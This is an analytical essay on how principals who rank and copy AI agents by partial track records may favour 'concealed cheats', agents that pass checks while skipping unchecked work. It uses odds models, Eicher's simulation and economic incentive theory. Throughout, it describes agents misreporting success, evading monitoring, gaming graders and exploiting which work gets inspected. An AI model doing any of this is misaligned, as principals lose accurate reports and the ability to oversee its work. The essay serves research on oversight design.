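# Selection for agents that appear faithful rather than agents that are faithful

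## How agents come to be chosen on records that show only part of their work

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as writing software or handling a customer's application, with some freedom in how they do so. People who run many agents cannot inspect everything the agents produce, so they decide which ones to keep, copy, train or trust with more responsibility based only on the work they inspected. AI safety researchers have asked whether this favours agents whose work looks good under inspection over agents whose work is good throughout.

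Suppose a software company runs 300 coding agents. Most use the same underlying language model, but they differ in their instructions, tools or extra training. Each agent finishes about twenty changes to the company's code a week, so together they finish about 6,000. An automatic test suite runs on every change, and a second language model grades it. The company's engineers have time to read about 300 of the changes, or one in twenty. At the end of the month, the company ranks the agents by their test results, their grades and any faults the engineers found. The top thirty get harder tasks and permission to alter the live product without asking first. The company replaces the bottom thirty with copies of the top thirty.

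The company here is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the agents work for and that decides what happens to them. A *check* is any procedure that inspects work and returns a verdict, so the test suite, the grading model and the engineers are all checks. An agent's *track record* is what the company has on file for it. *Picking* means keeping, promoting or copying some agents and dropping others, which changes which agents do the work without changing any of the agents. The company could also use the scores to train the agents. This is *reinforcing*, and it changes the agents themselves by making behaviour that scored well more frequent.

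An agent is *faithful* if it serves the principal's intentions equally well whether or not anyone checks its work. It is *apparently faithful* if its track record looks like that of a faithful agent, regardless of what it does when no one checks. A capable, faithful agent is normally also apparently faithful. Problems come from agents that are apparently faithful but not faithful, such as one that fixes a payments routine only for the cases the test suite covers and then reports the job as done.

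An incompetent agent, unlike an unfaithful one, makes mistakes wherever the work is hard for it, whether or not the work is checked, so its record gets worse as the checks go on. It may be entirely faithful, in the sense that it serves the principal equally poorly with or without inspection. An unfaithful agent does worse on unchecked work than on checked work of the same difficulty, though not necessarily out of ill will or according to a plan. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI systems should hand work to agents, observe that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they also cite controlled experiments in which models adjusted their behaviour to evaluations. They add that the opacity of delegated work makes incompetence and malice hard to tell apart. The distinction matters to the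 principal because more checking of the same kind will eventually expose an incompetent agent but may never expose an unfaithful one.

### The argument in four steps

The case for concern runs as follows.

1. The track record is incomplete. The engineers never open nineteen changes out of twenty, and even on the changes that every check covers, the checks register only some of the properties that the company cares about.
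2. Some unfaithful agents score at least as well as faithful ones.
3. The principal's decisions follow the record.
4. The share of such agents in the fleet, or the influence of those already in it, can therefore grow.

Most people who run large fleets of agents would accept that their records are incomplete and that they decide by them. The dispute is over how many unfaithful agents score well, and by how much they outscore faithful ones. If the two kinds score equally, the monthly ranking neither removes unfaithful agents nor favours them, and their share changes only by chance. Their influence may still grow, since those tied at the top earn the same promotion as faithful agents. For their share to rise steadily they must score higher, which could plausibly happen in two ways. An agent that skips work no check registers has more effort left for the work that counts. An agent that hides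 its own unfinished repair also keeps a fault off its record that a more candid agent would report.

However, the easiest way to pass a demanding test is often to do the job properly, and in those cases a high score is good evidence of good work. An agent that cuts corners also risks being caught each time an engineer looks at one of its changes. Whether the advantage of cutting corners outweighs that risk depends on the checks and the agents, and how fast the mix of agents then shifts can be calculated.

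Researchers discuss remedies for different parts of this chain. Diverse checks examine the same work in different ways, which makes it harder for an unfaithful agent to score as well as a faithful one. Random audits thoroughly inspect a random selection of work, which helps with the record's incompleteness because any piece of work could end up on it. Tests of generalization show how an agent behaves in situations unlike those in its record, which gives the principal more evidence for choosing an agent.

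### Where the idea comes from

The worry long predates AI agents. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The software company may well have found, before it ranked any agents, that those with high test scores wrote better code. Once it promotes agents by score, it also promotes those that reach high scores by other means, and the relation between score and quality weakens.

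Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them for research. Kerr did not blame the professors, who respond sensibly to those rewards. He was writing about people who shift their effort, but a principal with software agents can also replace half of them with exact copies of the other half, which a university cannot do with its staff.

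*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses how goals that are easy to measure crowd out those that are not. It also discusses selection. Machine learning searches through many possible systems and keeps the ones that perform well. Christiano argued that if the search finds a system that seeks influence, that system may perform very well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Its score would then not distinguish it from a system that simply does the job. This is the most worrying form of the claim in step two.

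Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems adapt to their environment and so determine which characteristics spread and which disappear. They liken gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error in training, to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and replicates. Gradient descent is therefore a form of reinforcing, and these choices are picking. Hammond and colleagues regard gradient descent as the most salient pressure on today's strongest systems, and expect that developers and users who discard agents for poor performance after deployment could matter more in future.

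They also consider it plausible that traits such as dishonesty and deception could spread where developers select systems by their performance relative to other agents, as a monthly ranking does. They rely mostly on an analogy with human evolution, but they do describe one experiment on selection among language models, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Populations of agents played a repeated game that set individual gain against the common good, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents frequently stayed below 60%. The same selection rule gave quite different results for different models. However, agents succeeded in that game by actually earning resources, so the experiment has no bearing on agents that only appear to succeed.

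### Present fleets and how people manage them

Three hundred agents is now a modest number. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released figures on its own use of AI in research, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents as one of the three things it sets out to measure. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or a little over 21,000.

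A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts in a thousand are flagged. If both figures describe the same traffic, the system handles 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see one in a million or fewer through this process.

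That fraction should be read with care because the 50 cases leave out the agents' work that Anthropic engineers read in the ordinary course of their jobs. But that reading is limited too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company by June 2026. And when a monitor built to stop dangerous actions permits a piece of research, that does not establish that the research was sound.

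Firms with smaller budgets face the same limits sooner. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, take the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractically expensive, and other companies hold much of the data and do not share it. Automatic classifiers that watch outputs in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running a model, and people must still review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of professionals in security operations centres report burnout.

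*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined whether agents misreport their work outside the laboratory. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severely evaded monitoring at about the same rate. If the 300 agents misreported 2% of their changes, that would be 120 changes a week, and the engineers, who read one in twenty, would open about six of them. The study was not designed to compare track records, so it shows that the misreporting needed for step two occurs, but not whether agents that misreport outscore the rest.

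People already use agents' records informally when deciding what to delegate. Engineers interviewed for Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* described a "trust progression" in which they start an agent on simple tasks and gradually give it more complex ones. They also prefer to delegate tasks whose results they can easily verify. Trust built on easily checked work may therefore later extend to work that is harder to check.

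Tomašev and colleagues propose a formal system for choosing agents by their records. They define reputation as a verifiable history of an agent's actions, used to predict its reliability and alignment. In its simplest form, this is a tamper-proof ledger of each task's outcome, the resources used, whether the agent kept to its deadlines and constraints, and how the client judged the result. They note that an agent could inflate such a record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, so they suggest a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a particular skill or context, and scores for how an agent works as well as for what it delivers.

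Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose a comparable scheme, in which software revokes an agent's permissions under rules fixed in advance. They concede that a digital signature proves where a record came from but cannot guarantee that it is true. The ledger has a similar limit, because protection against tampering preserves mistaken verdicts as reliably as correct ones.

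Reputation then determines how much freedom an agent gets, an arrangement Tomašev and colleagues call "graduated authority". Agents with little trust work under strict limits and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation "operate with minimal intervention". This is partly sensible, because human organisations relax supervision of proven staff, a manager can oversee only so many workers, and attention saved on reliable agents can go to unproven ones. But it assumes that an agent's good behaviour on the record predicts how it behaves when no record is kept, which is in doubt.

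If the assumption fails, lighter monitoring makes agents with hidden faults harder to catch. Suppose an agent commits a hidden fault in one task out of fifty, so that a thousand tasks contain twenty faults, and engineers recognise the fault in every faulty task they read. If they read one task in twenty, chosen at random, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the twenty faults. After the agent is promoted to more important tasks, they read only one in a hundred, and the chance falls to 18%. The agent behaves as before, but it is now much more likely to keep the clean record that earned it lighter monitoring.

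Tomašev and colleagues include safeguards. An automatic circuit breaker withdraws an agent's permissions if its reputation drops suddenly, and a fault found late still counts against the agent. Both depend on somebody finding the fault. Tomašev and colleagues would also break tasks down until the outcome of each part can be verified, which would shrink the unseen portion of the work where feasible. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, permissions would last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require human approval. For routine work that is easy to reverse, a reputation score above a set threshold can be enough for standing permission.

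## How picking on a record changes the mix of agents

How much picking favours unfaithful agents depends on how often each kind of agent passes the checks. The calculation is easiest if the principal keeps every agent that passed and drops every one that failed at the end of each round. A monthly ranking like the software company's is harder to calculate with, but it shifts the mix in the same direction, because agents with better results are more likely to stay.

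### The odds rule

Take a fleet of 1,000 agents in which 600 are faithful and 50 are concealed cheats, meaning unfaithful agents whose faults the checks seldom register. The odds of meeting a concealed cheat rather than a faithful agent are 50 to 600, or 1 to 12. In one round, 95% of the faithful agents and 99% of the concealed cheats pass. On average 570 faithful agents and 49.5 concealed cheats remain, and the odds are now about 1 to 11.5. Each group has shrunk according to its own pass rate, so the odds have changed by the ratio of the two rates:

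odds after a round = odds before it × (pass rate of concealed cheats ÷ pass rate of faithful agents)

The ratio here is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042, so the odds rise by about 4%. Picking does not change the agents, so the same ratio applies in every later round. After *n* rounds, the odds are the starting odds multiplied by 1.042 to the power of *n*.

Concealed cheats therefore gain on faithful agents only if they pass more often. If both pass equally often, the odds change only by chance. Making the checks stricter does not by itself shift the odds faster. Pass rates of 50% and 48% shift them almost exactly as fast as 99% and 95%, because the ratios are nearly the same, although the lower rates empty the fleet much sooner. Filling the gaps with copies of randomly chosen survivors does not affect the odds either, because every type grows in the same proportion.

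### Three types over a hundred rounds

The other 350 agents in the fleet are careless cheats. They also cut corners, but they often misjudge which work will be checked, and only half of them pass each round. The table tracks all three types. The pass rates are illustrative, and the results are averages, so a small fleet could differ from them by chance.

| Rounds completed | Faithful | Careless cheats | Concealed cheats | All unfaithful agents |
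|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 22.0% | 6.2% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 89.5% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 0.1% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | under 0.1% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 16.3% | under 0.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Selection helps the principal at first. Seven rounds cut the unfaithful share of the fleet from 40% to 10.5%, because nearly all the careless cheats fail. The unfaithful share does not exceed 40% again until round 51, and by then it consists entirely of agents that the checks seldom catch.

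Part of the early rise in the concealed cheats' share is harmless, because every remaining group's share grows when the careless cheats leave. If concealed cheats passed as often as faithful agents, their share would still rise from 5% to 7.7% and then stop. Any rise above 7.7% happens because they pass more often than faithful agents.

A type's share of the fleet grows in any round when its pass rate is above the fleet's average. The average starts at 79%, so the share of faithful agents, which pass 95% of the time, grows at first. By the end of the seventh round the average has risen above 95%, and from then on their share shrinks.

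How much this matters in practice depends on the length of a round. If a round is a month, 100 rounds take more than eight years, and a company will probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. If a round is a single change and an agent finishes twenty changes a week, 100 rounds take five weeks.

### Why faithful agents can lose

Faithful agents sometimes fail checks because they make honest mistakes or because the checks reject good work. A test may accept only one of several correct solutions, or a grading model may give an unusual solution a low score. A candid report that part of the job is unfinished may also count against the agent. The example assumes that 5% of faithful agents fail each round for these reasons combined.

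A concealed cheat would set off the same false alarms as a faithful agent if it did the same work in the same way. It avoids most of them only if it tries to pass the checks rather than do the job, giving a faulty test the answer it accepts and leaving unfinished work out of its report. The 1% of rounds it fails are then mostly those in which its cheating is detected.

Concealed cheats gain share in this example because the checks fail faithful agents five times as often as they fail concealed cheats. Even a check that catches a concealed cheat in only one round out of a hundred would shrink their share if it never failed a faithful agent. Concealed cheats would then make up 7% of the fleet after 10 rounds and 3% after 100. A principal can therefore reverse the trend without catching more cheats, by rechecking failed work and reinstating agents that were wrongly failed.

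If the two pass rates are swapped, so that faithful agents pass 99% of the time and concealed cheats 95%, the same procedure nearly eliminates concealed cheats instead of leaving them as most of the fleet. They make up 5.2% of the fleet after 10 rounds, about 1% after 50 and about 0.1% after 100.

The principal would have trouble telling which of the two was happening, because it sees how many agents pass but not their types. In the first ten rounds, the average pass rate climbs from about 80% to 95% in one fleet and to 99% in the other, so both look like successes. Concealed cheats are taking over the fleet at 95%, but its average keeps rising, to 98% after 100 rounds, because the cheats pass 99% of the time and the agents they replace pass 95% of the time.

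Copying makes the shift much larger. If the company fills each vacancy with a new agent from the original mix instead of copying a survivor, no type takes over. A faithful agent lasts 20 rounds on average, a careless cheat 2 and a concealed cheat 100. Multiplying each type's share of the new arrivals by how long it lasts gives the mix the fleet eventually reaches, which is 68% faithful, 4% careless and 28% concealed. But concealed cheats still make up 84% of the agents that have passed 100 rounds in a row, the same share as in the table. A principal that gives its most sensitive work to the agents with the longest clean records will therefore mostly choose concealed cheats.

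It takes data, not just arithmetic, to determine whether agents that hide their cheating pass more often than faithful agents, and Zhang's study of coding sessions left the question open.

### Eicher's simulation of test scores and true values

The example assumes a pass rate for each type. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) instead derived test results from what each model contains. The study is a computer simulation of populations under selection and uses no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in use. A model's result is the average score of the beliefs that the test questions happen to bring out. Models with better results are more likely to leave copies in the next generation, and true value has no direct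 influence on which models survive.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but its score is positive. Such a belief is closer to a fault that the test happens to reward than to a lie, because the label doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

The first experiments varied the correlation between score and value, with 50 runs at each setting. When the two were unrelated, 34.7% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive and the average true value was slightly below zero, compared with no deceptive beliefs and an average of about 0.4 when they were perfectly correlated. The test results stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 at every setting, so an evaluator who saw only those results could not have told a valuable population from a worthless one. Stronger selection brought populations to their final state sooner but made little difference to what that state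 was.

In these runs, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is exactly ¼ − arcsin(ρ) ÷ (2π), where ρ is the correlation between score and value. This share is about 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and 25% at zero correlation, where selection raised it by about ten percentage points. When score and value are unrelated, half of the beliefs with positive scores are harmful, and selection by score cannot separate them from the useful ones. It replaces low-scoring beliefs with high-scoring beliefs of both kinds, so the deceptive share rises even though selection does not prefer harmful beliefs to useful ones.

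In a second set of experiments, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters: a benign one with an average value and average score of 0.7, a neutral one with a value of 0.1 and a score of 0.2, and a deceptive one with a value of −0.7 and a score of 0.7. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end, a result Eicher calls "troubling".

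The rise from 10% to 31.8% is less troubling than it looks, because the two percentages count different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs that came from the deceptive cluster. The 31.8% is the share of all beliefs, from any cluster, that combine a negative value with a positive score. Many neutral beliefs fit that description by chance, because their average value is barely above zero, and so do some benign ones. If the benign and neutral clusters split the remaining 90% equally, and value and score vary independently within each cluster, then Eicher's definition would class 23% to 26% of the beliefs as deceptive before any selection, for any standard deviation between 0.3 and 1. By that definition, the deceptive share probably rises from about a quarter to about a third.

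The simulation also leaves open the main question, whether harmful traits score as well as good ones, because it assumes that they do. Eicher gave the deceptive cluster the same average score as the benign one, which corresponds to equal pass rates in the odds rule. Both clusters should then gain on the neutral cluster, but neither should gain on the other except by chance. If the other 90% of beliefs is again split equally between benign and neutral, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster from 10% of the total to 18% at most.

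Eicher then let the copies vary by randomly swapping some of a model's beliefs for others. Under strong selection, this raised the final test result from 0.70 to 0.96 but did not raise the true value. In the runs with variation, the true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058), a small difference given how much individual runs varied.

The last experiments changed the tests over time. When new questions targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common, and nothing else about the tests changed, average true value fell by 0.06. When the correlation between score and value gradually improved, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test results also fell, and the gain in true value was too small to be statistically significant. The best outcome came from combining new questions, an improving correlation and varied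 copies, with the share of deceptive beliefs falling by 8.7 percentage points and true value rising by 0.12.

Eicher concludes by presenting the combination as an improvement on all three measures, but the test results in that scenario were indistinguishable from the baseline. Eicher also ran no experiments with only two of the three ingredients, so the new questions may have contributed little and the improving correlation may have produced most of the gains. That would fit the first experiments, in which the correlation mattered far more than anything else.

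### Frank's model of honest people and mimics

In the worked example, the checks stay equally strict however many cheats there are. The economist Robert Frank studied a population in which people decide for themselves whether scrutiny is worth the trouble. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. He argued that being known as someone who blushes when lying can be a great advantage, because it gives other people reason to trust you. He developed the argument in a book, *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank regards emotions as commitment devices. In Frank's view, guilt keeps a person from cheating even when they calculate that cheating would benefit them.

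The model has honest people, who never cheat a partner even when nobody could punish them, and dishonest people, who always do. Any two people can enter a full joint venture, which requires trust, or a limited one, which does not. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review that works through the algebra, includes a case with evenly spaced payoffs. In a full venture, two honest partners earn 3 units each, and two dishonest partners earn 2 each. If a dishonest person is paired with an honest one, the dishonest person earns 4 and the honest one earns 1. Anyone in a limited venture earns 2. The type that earns more on average becomes more common.

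Everyone also gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a facial expression. If the signal reveals a person's type perfectly and reading it takes no effort, honest people pair up with one another and earn 3, while dishonest people are left with 2. Honest people then take over the population.

If the signal is blurred, some dishonest people seem as trustworthy as some honest ones. An honest person has to use a potential partner's signal and how common honesty is to estimate the chance that the partner is honest. With these payoffs, the full venture is worth entering if that chance is above one half. People with strong signals pair with others whose signals are equally strong.

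Neither an all-honest nor an all-dishonest population is stable under these conditions. When honest people are very rare, they trust only partners whose signal no dishonest person could produce. A few of them find each other and earn 3, which raises the honest average slightly above the dishonest average of 2, so their numbers grow. When nearly everyone is honest, people trust all but the most suspicious-looking strangers. Most dishonest people then earn 4, which puts their average well above the honest 3, so dishonesty spreads. The population settles at the mix where both types earn the same, which is roughly half and half with the payoffs and signals in 鵜野's example.

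If scrutinising a partner uses up part of the payoff, honest and dishonest people coexist even when scrutiny is perfectly accurate. Suppose an honest person can learn a partner's type for certain by giving up half a unit. Someone who does this and finds an honest partner is left with 2.5 units. If the share of honest people is *h*, someone who trusts the first partner they meet earns 1 + 2*h* on average, which is more than 2.5 once *h* is above 75%. Below 75%, honest people scrutinise partners and avoid the dishonest, who earn 2 from one another and become less common. Above 75%, honest people stop scrutinising, and dishonest people earn one unit more than they do and spread. The population therefore stays around 75% honest.

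If scrutiny costs only 0.2 units, the mix balances at 90% honest people, and at 0.8 units it balances at 60%. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching summary from Living Economics, draws a matching general lesson from Frank, that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will have. Once scrutiny costs a full unit, it cancels the whole gain from trust, and honest people do no better than they would in a limited venture.

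A fleet of agents could settle at a mixture in the same way if the principal relaxed its checks as faults became rare and tightened them as faults became common. But the principal must notice that faults are becoming common before it can respond. In Frank's model, a cheated partner receives 1 instead of 3 and knows it. A company whose checks miss a fault may suffer no loss that it can trace to an agent, or may suffer one only much later. It may then relax its checks because the record looks clean, and see no reason to tighten them again while the concealed cheats multiply, so Frank's mixture is in this respect an optimistic forecast for a fleet.

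### What pretending costs

Frank's result depends on dishonest people being imperfect mimics. If they could produce the full honest signal without giving anything up, the signal would carry no information. The honest share would shrink until trusting a stranger was no longer worthwhile, and then everyone would choose the limited venture. If mimicry were impossible, honest people would replace dishonest ones. Mixed populations occur between these extremes, with a larger honest share when pretending is harder.

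The best argument that faithful agents will win is that they don't need to pretend. A faithful agent only has to do the job and report what it did, while a concealed cheat has to work out what the checks cover, do that part well, skip something else and write a report in which nothing looks out of place. In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman makes the same argument about people. Most of us lie badly, so being honest is the easiest way to seem honest. Friedman compares people to a computer that slows down when it has twice as many calculations to do.

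Friedman adds the qualification that if everyone were honest, employers would have no reason to spend effort telling honest workers from pretenders. This leads back to Frank's mixture, because a moderately competent liar could then collect both the higher wage for honesty and the proceeds of cheating.

Faithful agents do not need a costly signal to prove their faithfulness either. Biologists had proposed that costs keep animal signals honest. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) gives counterexamples in two standard signalling games, in which honest signals cost nothing even though the parties' interests conflict.

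The odds rule can account for the effort of pretending as a lower pass rate. In the first example, the concealed cheats' pass rate was four percentage points higher than the faithful agents'. If pretending lowers it by two points, to 97%, the cheats need 100 rounds instead of 50 to reach 40% of the fleet. With a reduction of exactly four points, the ratio of cheats to faithful agents stays the same, and with a larger reduction, it falls.

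Experiments with people show that being partly recognisable may not be enough to protect the honest. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, discussed studies in which people could make each other promises face to face before playing a game like Frank's joint venture. Participants predicted their partners' behaviour better than chance, which others had taken as support for theories like Frank's, but Fehr and Fischbacher found that selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated on condition that others did. Frank's (2005) reply, also called *Altruists with Green Beards*, kept his own standard that an economist may credit people with a taste such as honesty only if it plausibly does not hold them back in competition for resources. By that standard, the selfish players' higher earnings count against his theory, at least for short meetings between strangers.

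Pretending may also be easier for an AI agent than for a person. A person has to attend to other things while lying and may blush, but an agent's written report need not contain any such involuntary sign. More capable agents can probably pretend using a smaller share of their effort, and they also save effort on the work they skip. If the engineers read one change in twenty and an agent can tell which one, the effort it saves on the other nineteen could easily outweigh the effort of doing that one well. If it can't tell, it has to do all twenty well or risk exposure, so it saves little. Copying makes pretending easier still, because an agent that has found a successful way to cut corners passes it on in full to every copy, whereas each new human liar has to learn the skill.

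The argument that pretending takes effort, and so lowers an agent's pass rate, applies only to agents that pretend. An unfaithful agent may instead have picked up a habit of neglecting error messages that users rarely see, because no test has ever covered them. It does not monitor the checks or disguise anything, and its reports are sincere, though incomplete. It spends no effort on pretending, and the time it saves by neglecting error messages may raise its pass rate a little.

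## How visible metrics draw effort away from what they stand for

An agent can neglect error messages that no test covers just because it spends its effort elsewhere, even if it has no hidden goal. Economists have long studied this pattern in people. Workers have limited time and attention, so rewarding one kind of work gives them a reason to spend less time on another.

Metric gaming means raising a measured score without the improvement that the score should indicate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses "gaming" only for strategic behaviour that makes people appear more eligible for a favourable automated decision than they are. People who respond to a metric by becoming more eligible are not gaming it, and a strategic response can even correct an algorithm's mistake. In the software company, an agent games the grade if it surrounds weak code with confident comments.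 An agent that writes clearer code because the grading model rewards clarity has improved, and one that rewords a sound but unusual solution so that the grading model stops rejecting it has corrected a grading error.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

The standard account of how effort shifts comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models mostly dealt with how strongly to reward a worker for a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker with several tasks, or one task with several dimensions, and use the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an example. A teacher can drill pupils for the test or encourage their curiosity, but the school can measure only the test results. Prendergast's (1999) review of research on incentives adds the example of a baseball player with a bonus for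 home runs, who will try to hit them even when the game calls for something else.

In the most extreme version of the model, the worker finds effort equally burdensome on either task and will put in some effort without a bonus. The employer needs both tasks done but can measure only one. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and divides the effort as the employer asks. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, leads the worker to move all effort to it. If the employer benefits only when both tasks are done, the bonus eliminates that benefit. A fixed wage is then the best contract, even though it does not reward measured performance.

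A milder version, with invented numbers, shows why weak incentives can beat both strong ones and none. Suppose an agent gains 1 from each unit of effort on either kind of work, because it is inclined to do both, and a further *r* from each unit of measured work. Call its effort on measured work *m* and its effort on unmeasured work *u*, and let the total cost of effort be ½(*m*² + *u*² + *mu*). Because of the term *mu*, more effort on one kind of work makes a further unit of the other more costly. The agent does best by choosing

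*m* = (0.5 + *r*) ÷ 0.75 and *u* = (0.5 − 0.5*r*) ÷ 0.75

If the principal needs both kinds of work, *m* × *u* is a simple measure of the value it receives.

| Extra reward for measured work (*r*) | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward helps because the agent does more work in total. At a reward of 0.5, the loss of unmeasured work cancels that gain, and at 1 the agent does no unmeasured work. Measured output rises all the way down the table, so a principal that watched only the metric would keep raising the reward.

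The result depends on the two kinds of work competing. If the *mu* term were negative, effort on one task would make the other easier, and rewarding measured work would increase both. Some coding work is probably like this. An agent has to understand a payments routine to pass a thorough test of it, and that understanding also helps the agent handle cases the test leaves out.

Selection can change how a fleet of AI agents divides its effort, even though the agents draw no wages and many don't know how the company ranks them. Each agent has limited computation and time for a task. Suppose the 300 coding agents differ by accident in how they divide these between tested and untested work. The agents that devote more to tested work rank higher each month, and the company copies them. The fleet's average then shifts toward tested work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted for workers chasing a bonus,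 although no individual agent changes how it works.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks into jobs. An employer can put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, then attach strong incentives only to the first. The company could have some agents write code that tests can check and others write error messages and documentation, and rank only the coders by test results. This protects unmeasured work only where the company can separate it from measured work. Handling untested cases carefully is part of writing the routine, so the company can't assign it to a different agent.

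### How much of a high score is quality

Agents also differ in how well they turn effort into score without improving the work, whether through a fluent style of reporting or a habit of handling exactly the cases that tests tend to cover. The simplest way to represent this is to write the score as a sum:

score = quality + gaming ability

Suppose both parts follow a normal distribution across the fleet and are independent of each other, and the principal sees only the score. When an agent scores above the fleet's average, part of the surplus comes from quality and part from gaming. On average, the share that comes from quality is

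var(quality) ÷ (var(quality) + var(gaming ability))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and gaming ability one of 0.5, the share is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. An agent ten points above average is probably about eight points better and two points better at gaming. If gaming ability has a standard deviation of 2, the share is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and the same ten points represent only two points of quality.

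Promoting agents by score still raises average quality in both fleets. If the company could see quality directly and promoted the best tenth of its agents, they would be about 1.75 points better than average. When it promotes the top tenth by score, they are about 1.6 points better in the fleet where gaming ability varies little and 0.8 points better in the fleet where it varies a lot. But the agents promoted in the high-variation fleet are also 3.1 points above average in gaming ability, so they stand out far more for gaming than for programming.

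The formula changes if the two abilities are correlated. Good programmers may also be good at satisfying tests, in which case the score is a somewhat better guide than the formula implies. But if the agents that game most also do the worst work, selecting by score can make the fleet worse. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for gaming, and a correlation below −0.5, agents with above-average scores are on average below average in quality.

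Luck in the measurements lowers the quality share in the same way, but a longer record of the same tests averages out luck, whereas it does not reduce the effect of gaming ability. Luck matters more when many near-copies compete. If ten agents are equally good and luck moves each score with a standard deviation of 1, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in public rankings that compare AI models by users' preferences, where a developer could improve its top model's rank by entering many variants of it. The developer is then gaming the metric, even if the models do nothing differently.

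### Higher stakes and muddled information

The formula treats the spread of gaming as fixed. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Muddled Information* that this spread grows with the stakes. In their model, people differ in their "natural action", meaning what they would do if nobody judged them by it, and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. They apply the idea to credit scores, school tests and web searches.

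The mechanism is easiest to see in a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), which writes the score as

score = quality + stakes × gaming ability

Here the stakes combine how easy the score is to manipulate with how much weight the decision-maker puts on it. A person raises their score until another point isn't worth the effort. People who are better at gaming the score raise it further before they stop, and everyone raises it further when a point is worth more.

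Doubling the stakes doubles the standard deviation of gaming in the score and quadruples its variance. If gaming ability in a fleet has a standard deviation of 0.5, the quality share is 80% at stakes of 1, 50% at stakes of 2, and 20% at stakes of 4. The two fleets compared earlier could therefore be the same fleet before and after the company began promoting agents by score.

Gaming makes scores less informative because some agents gain more from it than others. If all agents gamed equally well, higher stakes would raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking intact. Exact copies of one agent would game equally well, but ranking them would be of little use.

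Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to putting less weight on the score than the data seem to justify. In their example, quality and gaming ability have equal spread and are unrelated. A decision-maker who ignores manipulation takes the score at face value, with a weight of 1. One who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data settles at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59. By the paper's formula for average squared error, a weight of 1 gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the score and judging everyone as average. A weight of 0.68 reduces the error to about 0.32, and 0.59 reduces it to about 0.29.

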